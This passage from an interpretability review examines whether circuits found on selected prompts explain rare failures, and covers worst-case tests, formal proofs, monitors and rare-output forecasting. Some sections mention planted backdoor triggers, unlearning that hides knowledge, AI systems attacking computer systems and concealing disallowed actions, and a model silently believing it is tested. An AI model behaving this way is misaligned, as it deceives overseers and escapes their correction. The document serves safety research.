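The overconfidence circuit has the same limitation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer, the confidence score fell by 7.7, almost as much as when they inserted the right answer (8.5). The ten most important components were the same in both cases. The circuit therefore helps set the stated confidence but does not detect whether the answer is true. Only about three of those ten components were also among the top ten for retrieving the answer.

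### Prompts chosen to be clear-cut

All these circuits depend on the prompts researchers chose, and several studies used only prompts with a clear effect. Cheng and colleagues kept only the cases where their push changed a refusal into an answer or the reverse. They also skipped every word on which the pushed and normal models agreed.

Chen, Ying and colleagues started with 2,476 questions and kept only those that passed four checks. The model had to answer correctly on its own, still answer correctly after the researchers swapped the answer labels or the answer texts, and then switch to a wrong answer after seeing at least one mistaken opinion. For each remaining question, they used the mistaken opinion with the strongest effect. Filtering the questions makes the experiment cleaner, but it removes those the model was unsure about, where other components might determine whether it agrees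 with the user.

In the overconfidence study, Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit using only wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply lowered the model's confidence. It made sense to separate these from wrong answers for which the truth raised its confidence, since the opposite effects would otherwise cancel. But when they repeated the search on the second group, none of the ten most important components were the same. A circuit for one group therefore doesn't explain how the model sets its confidence in general.

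Selecting prompts by the model's response can also narrow the range of topics. Qwen3 8B refused only 9 of Frank's 120 politically sensitive prompts, and 8 of those 9 were about Tiananmen. Anyone who studied only the refused prompts would learn almost nothing about how the model handles the other 14 topics.

Other results suggest that the main components are not just a product of the selection. Siu and colleagues tested the components they found on 512 new requests from six collections. In one of Frank's rankings of Qwen's heads, the top three stayed the same with larger sets of prompts, but about half of those ranked 7th to 20th changed. The strongest components may therefore be fairly stable, even though the prompts affect which weaker ones are included in the circuit.

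Zhao and colleagues also adjusted their ten components on all the questions, including those they had left out of the search. On one set of questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The components therefore influence confidence well beyond the selected prompts. But a model that always stated its average accuracy would have a gap of zero, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

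Researchers could measure how much the choice of prompts matters by searching for two circuits for the same behavior, one using only clear-cut prompts and the other using a broad sample. Both circuits would have to reach the same faithfulness on new prompts from the broad sample. If the second circuit needed many more components, selecting clear-cut prompts would have made the behavior look more concentrated than it is. For refusal, the broad sample should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a circuit that refuses everything would pass.

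## Rare failures and the argument from strong paths to safety

Even a broad sample of prompts will probably miss a failure that is rare enough. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10,000, and its margin on those inputs is −3.5 instead of +3.5. The failures lower the average margin by only 0.0007, so neither the average nor a faithfulness score based on it would reveal the problem.

If a share $p$ of inputs cause a failure, the chance that $n$ random test prompts include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, this gives:

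| Test prompts | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

A model that fails on one request in 10,000 and handles a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. Even if $n$ tests produce no failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 200 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day.

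These figures are reliable only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare inputs can become much more common when conditions change, especially when attackers look for them.

### An argument in four premises

Circuit analysis seems to offer a way around this problem, because someone who understands how a model works may not have to wait for it to fail. But to conclude that a behavior is safe after inspecting only the strongest paths, one has to assume four things:

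1. The circuit reproduces the behavior on the test prompts.
2. The same circuit operates on the inputs the model receives in deployment.
3. The remainder is negligible on every input, and not only on average.
4. The parts of the remainder do not act together.

The last premise matters because researchers often ablate components one at a time. Even if ablating each component in the remainder has little effect, ablating all of them together could have a large effect.

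The premise about test prompts has the most support, since many published circuits reproduce most of the average margin. It is weaker for individual prompts. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects agreed with GPT-2 small on nearly all the prompts the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. A safety reviewer cares most about those errors. Researchers could choose circuits that match the model prompt by prompt, including its mistakes, but that would strengthen only this premise and not the other three.

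### Does the same circuit operate on other inputs?

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with changes much smaller than the gap between a test set and real use. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the kind of words but keeping the underlying rule. They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than the noise between test samples.

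These are the results for 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The repeated sequences show that changing the prompts doesn't always matter, which fits the earlier evidence that copying relies on an unusually uniform mechanism.

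A defender of the premise could reply that researchers should use more varied prompts, which does help. In Llama, a circuit found on an equal mix of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes but 0.12 on addition. Across the mixtures the researchers tested, 88–99% of the edges in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had apparently merged two mechanisms into one circuit.

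Mixing prompts helps much less with rare inputs. A set of 600 random prompts has a 94% chance of containing no example of a one-in-10,000 failure. A larger set may contain some, but the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that scores 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and 0 on the rest averages 0.0001, which ranks below an edge that scores 0.001 on every prompt. The researchers warn that averaging may only partly recover mechanisms that are active on few examples.

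### Is the remainder negligible on every input?

Answering this requires looking at the worst prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt, set the rest of the network to its values on the corrupted prompt, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the intact model's.

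| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The circuit for later years held up best. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's.

On the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter named "file". The circuit tended to predict "file", which the clean prompt did not contain. The information about "file" must have come through the remainder, because only the remainder received values from the corrupted prompt. So the parts outside a circuit can push strongly toward a particular answer on some inputs.

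In the indirect-object task, the worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when the prompt mentions something romantic. This explanation is a hypothesis, though they found further evidence that romantic objects are associated with poor performance. Their prompts used only eight objects, so other objects might give worse results.

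But this test was harsher than the original experiments, in which the corrupted prompts differed from the clean ones only in the names. These pairs could also differ in the object and the place, so the remainder supplied wrong information about much more than the names. This helps explain why even the average divergence is so high. The results are stronger evidence that the remainder carries information than that it causes errors in the intact model.

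One response is to measure the worst cases statistically. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and 31,236 are enough for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Covering all but one prompt in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 samples if the worst of them is used as the limit. Worst-case testing therefore needs more samples as failures get rarer, just as looking for the failures directly does. It also doesn't measure how badly the circuit does on the prompts beyond the limit.

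### Circuits with guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without sampling them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits whose outputs provably stay within a set tolerance of the full network's outputs for every input in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one.

The researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. Verification software then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves a component out only if the proof still succeeds.

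Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks only sampled inputs. A circuit is "robust" here if it stays within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Robust, proved | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 100% | 10 minutes |
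| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 100% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, but the sampled search took less than a second on average. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the remainder's values vary over a continuous range. Circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance in 33–63% of cases, compared with 100% for circuits chosen by proof. Using a range of values partly answers the objection that a faithfulness score depends on an arbitrary reference value.

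So far the method works on small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, with circuits of up to about 66 filters. Current verification tools can't handle leading models. The guarantees also apply only near the images the researchers chose, so they don't rule out a rare failure elsewhere. Text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in pixels, because replacing one word can change the meaning of a sentence completely. And even with a proof that the circuit matches the model, someone still has to understand the circuit to judge whether the model behaves well.

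### Can the parts of the remainder act together?

Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six parts, whose answer flips each time a part outputs a 1. One part always outputs the right answer. Two others copy the same irrelevant input, so their flips cancel, and the flips from the remaining three also cancel. Removing all five of these other parts therefore leaves the answer unchanged on every input, but removing only one of the two that copy the irrelevant input makes the answer wrong whenever that input is 1.

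In the toy network, the two parts always cancel because they compute the same thing. In a trained network, two parts might cancel only on inputs similar to the training data. An unusual input could then activate one without the other, and a remainder that had no effect in any test would change the answer.

Unused connections could have a similar effect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer to study connections that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behavior. Such connections can arise because many learned features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. This may explain the large weights between features that are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many weights between features went unused across millions of tokens. An input that activated both features connected by such a weight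 would send a signal along a connection that a search on ordinary prompts would not rank highly. However, the existence of these weights does not show that they cause failures.

Weak contributions could also add up. Suppose the strong paths give every prompt a margin of 3.56, and 1,000 weak contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats each, as in the earlier calculation. If their sum follows a normal distribution, the chance that it reverses the answer is:

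| Correlation between each pair | Chance of reversing the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in about $10^{29}$ |
| 0.008 | 1 in about 11,500 |
| 0.01 | 1 in about 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 1 in about 8 |

The premise holds if the contributions are independent, but a correlation of 0.008 between pairs of them is enough to produce a failure rate of nearly one in 10,000. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to detect by checking each pair in 1,000 prompts.

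A defender could reply that researchers can instead measure how much the total varies. If its standard deviation were 0.3 nats, a change of 3.56 nats would be practically impossible under a normal distribution. But this reply relies on the distribution being normal, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that activity in language models has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

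### Two sources of rare failure

A rare failure could come from a strong path that is seldom active. That path would be missing from a backbone drawn on ordinary prompts, but one drawn on the input that causes the failure should include it, unless error nodes hide part of the path.

Planted triggers are good evidence that this happens, since removing a small fraction of a model's neurons can stop the response to the trigger. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. This let them find the neurons behind trained-in behaviors, including backdoors, and build auditing methods that detect such behaviors from the weights. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead, sometimes through a mechanism resembling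 a backdoor.

Most of these are behaviors that someone deliberately trained into a model, and the comparison requires a version of the model from before that training. The response to "file" on the Python task is a possible natural example, but it came from an artificial test. The evidence shows that models can contain strong, seldom-used paths, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary rare failures comes from them.

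A rare failure could also come from many weak contributions that happen to align. Suppose that on some input, a few strong paths contribute a total of +3.56 toward the right answer, and 1,000 weak ones contribute −0.004 each. The sum is −0.44, so the model gives the wrong answer. A backbone of the strongest paths on that input would still favor the right answer. Comparing its output with the model's would reveal that something was missing, but not what.

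This second source is still a conjecture. The in-context learning experiments showed that hundreds of heads with negligible individual effects can together change a margin, but they measured average effects on ordinary prompts and did not trace a rare failure to such an alignment.

### A backbone for each input

Researchers can avoid assuming that one circuit works for every input by drawing a separate backbone for each, as they do with attribution graphs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* cites work in which Franco and colleagues recommend circuits for specific prompts, even on the indirect object task.

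Nobody could read a million graphs a day, so a practical version has to sort them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tries this by grouping prompts before searching for circuits:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Group prompts with similar numbers, then find one circuit for each group.

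The method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. It also separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary in two pairs. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

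Rare failures would be harder to sort, because a mechanism active on one prompt in 10,000 would probably appear in too few prompts to form a group. It might still show up as a single prompt with an unusual set of edges. Weak contributions that push in the same direction could be missed even then, because the method ignores the edges that account for the last 1% of the score and does not record whether the edges it marks push in the same direction.

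### Watching the remainder

Another option is to keep a circuit as the explanation of normal behavior and monitor the rest of the network. On each input, a monitor could run the model once normally and once with the rest of the network ablated, then measure the difference between the outputs. An unusually large difference would mean that the rest of the network was doing something unusual. This could detect both a rarely used strong path and weak contributions that happen to align, because it measures the total effect of everything outside the circuit.

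The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day and fails on 100 of them. If a monitor catches 90 of those failures but also flags one harmless request in 1,000, it produces about 1,090 alerts, of which about 8% are real. A poor circuit would lead to more false alarms, because the parts of the model outside it would have large effects on ordinary inputs too. The monitor would also miss failures that the circuit itself produces, such as the wrong answers GPT-2 small gives when an added sentence repeats the right name.

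### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Developers can also estimate the probability of a failure without explaining the failure. Wu and Hilton tested ways to do this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of various kinds, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would have the highest logit. They used about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

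Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. If an input has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution and one in 100 under the new one, each appearance gets a weight of 1/10,000.

Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity instead of searching for inputs. The better of its two versions splits the final activity on each run into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. Finally, it calculates how many of these would produce the token.

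Importance sampling was usually more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the failure, so it can estimate the probability as zero when those inputs are hard to find. Activation extrapolation avoids that problem by assuming that the two parts of the activity vary independently, which resembles the assumption that the parts of the remainder don't act together. Parulekar and Liu point out that the method removes correlations between the two parts but not other kinds of dependence. They found that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

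Their own method breaks a small probability into a series of larger ones. For example, one in 100 million is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the patterns of activity that come closest to producing the target, creates variations of them, and requires the next patterns to come closer still. The variations must be plausible under a fitted model of normal activity, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

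Which method is better depends partly on the cost of different errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their method beat activation extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could do better because its estimates tend to be too high.

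Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made forecasts for much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A request that the model almost always refuses may still have a probability of one in a million.

The forecast extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test. If $p$ is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ requests, the method assumes that $-\ln(-\ln p)$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$, once $n$ is large enough. Each tenfold increase in requests then shrinks $-\ln p$ by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

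| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might think the risk was negligible.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest request were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

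The forecasts use only the ten highest scores and assume that test and real requests come from the same distribution. They suit failures whose probability rises gradually from one request to the next. A planted trigger could make that probability jump from almost zero to almost one, and the scores might not reveal this risk if none of the 900 test requests contained the trigger.

### What Anthropic now expects from interpretability

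Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

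Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, does this much better than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and developers need to explain why.

Investigating failures and monitoring inputs both require less than the four-premise argument does. An investigator starts with a known failure and can examine the model's activity on the input that caused it. A monitor can examine each input as it arrives, without assuming that one circuit covers them all. But an investigation begins only after a failure, and a monitor can't show in advance that a model has no rare failures.

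Anthropic has already used one such tool, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method trains one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description could score well and still omit a weak signal. Such an omission could matter because, as the experiments on learned features showed, a small part of a model's activity can have a large effect on its answer.
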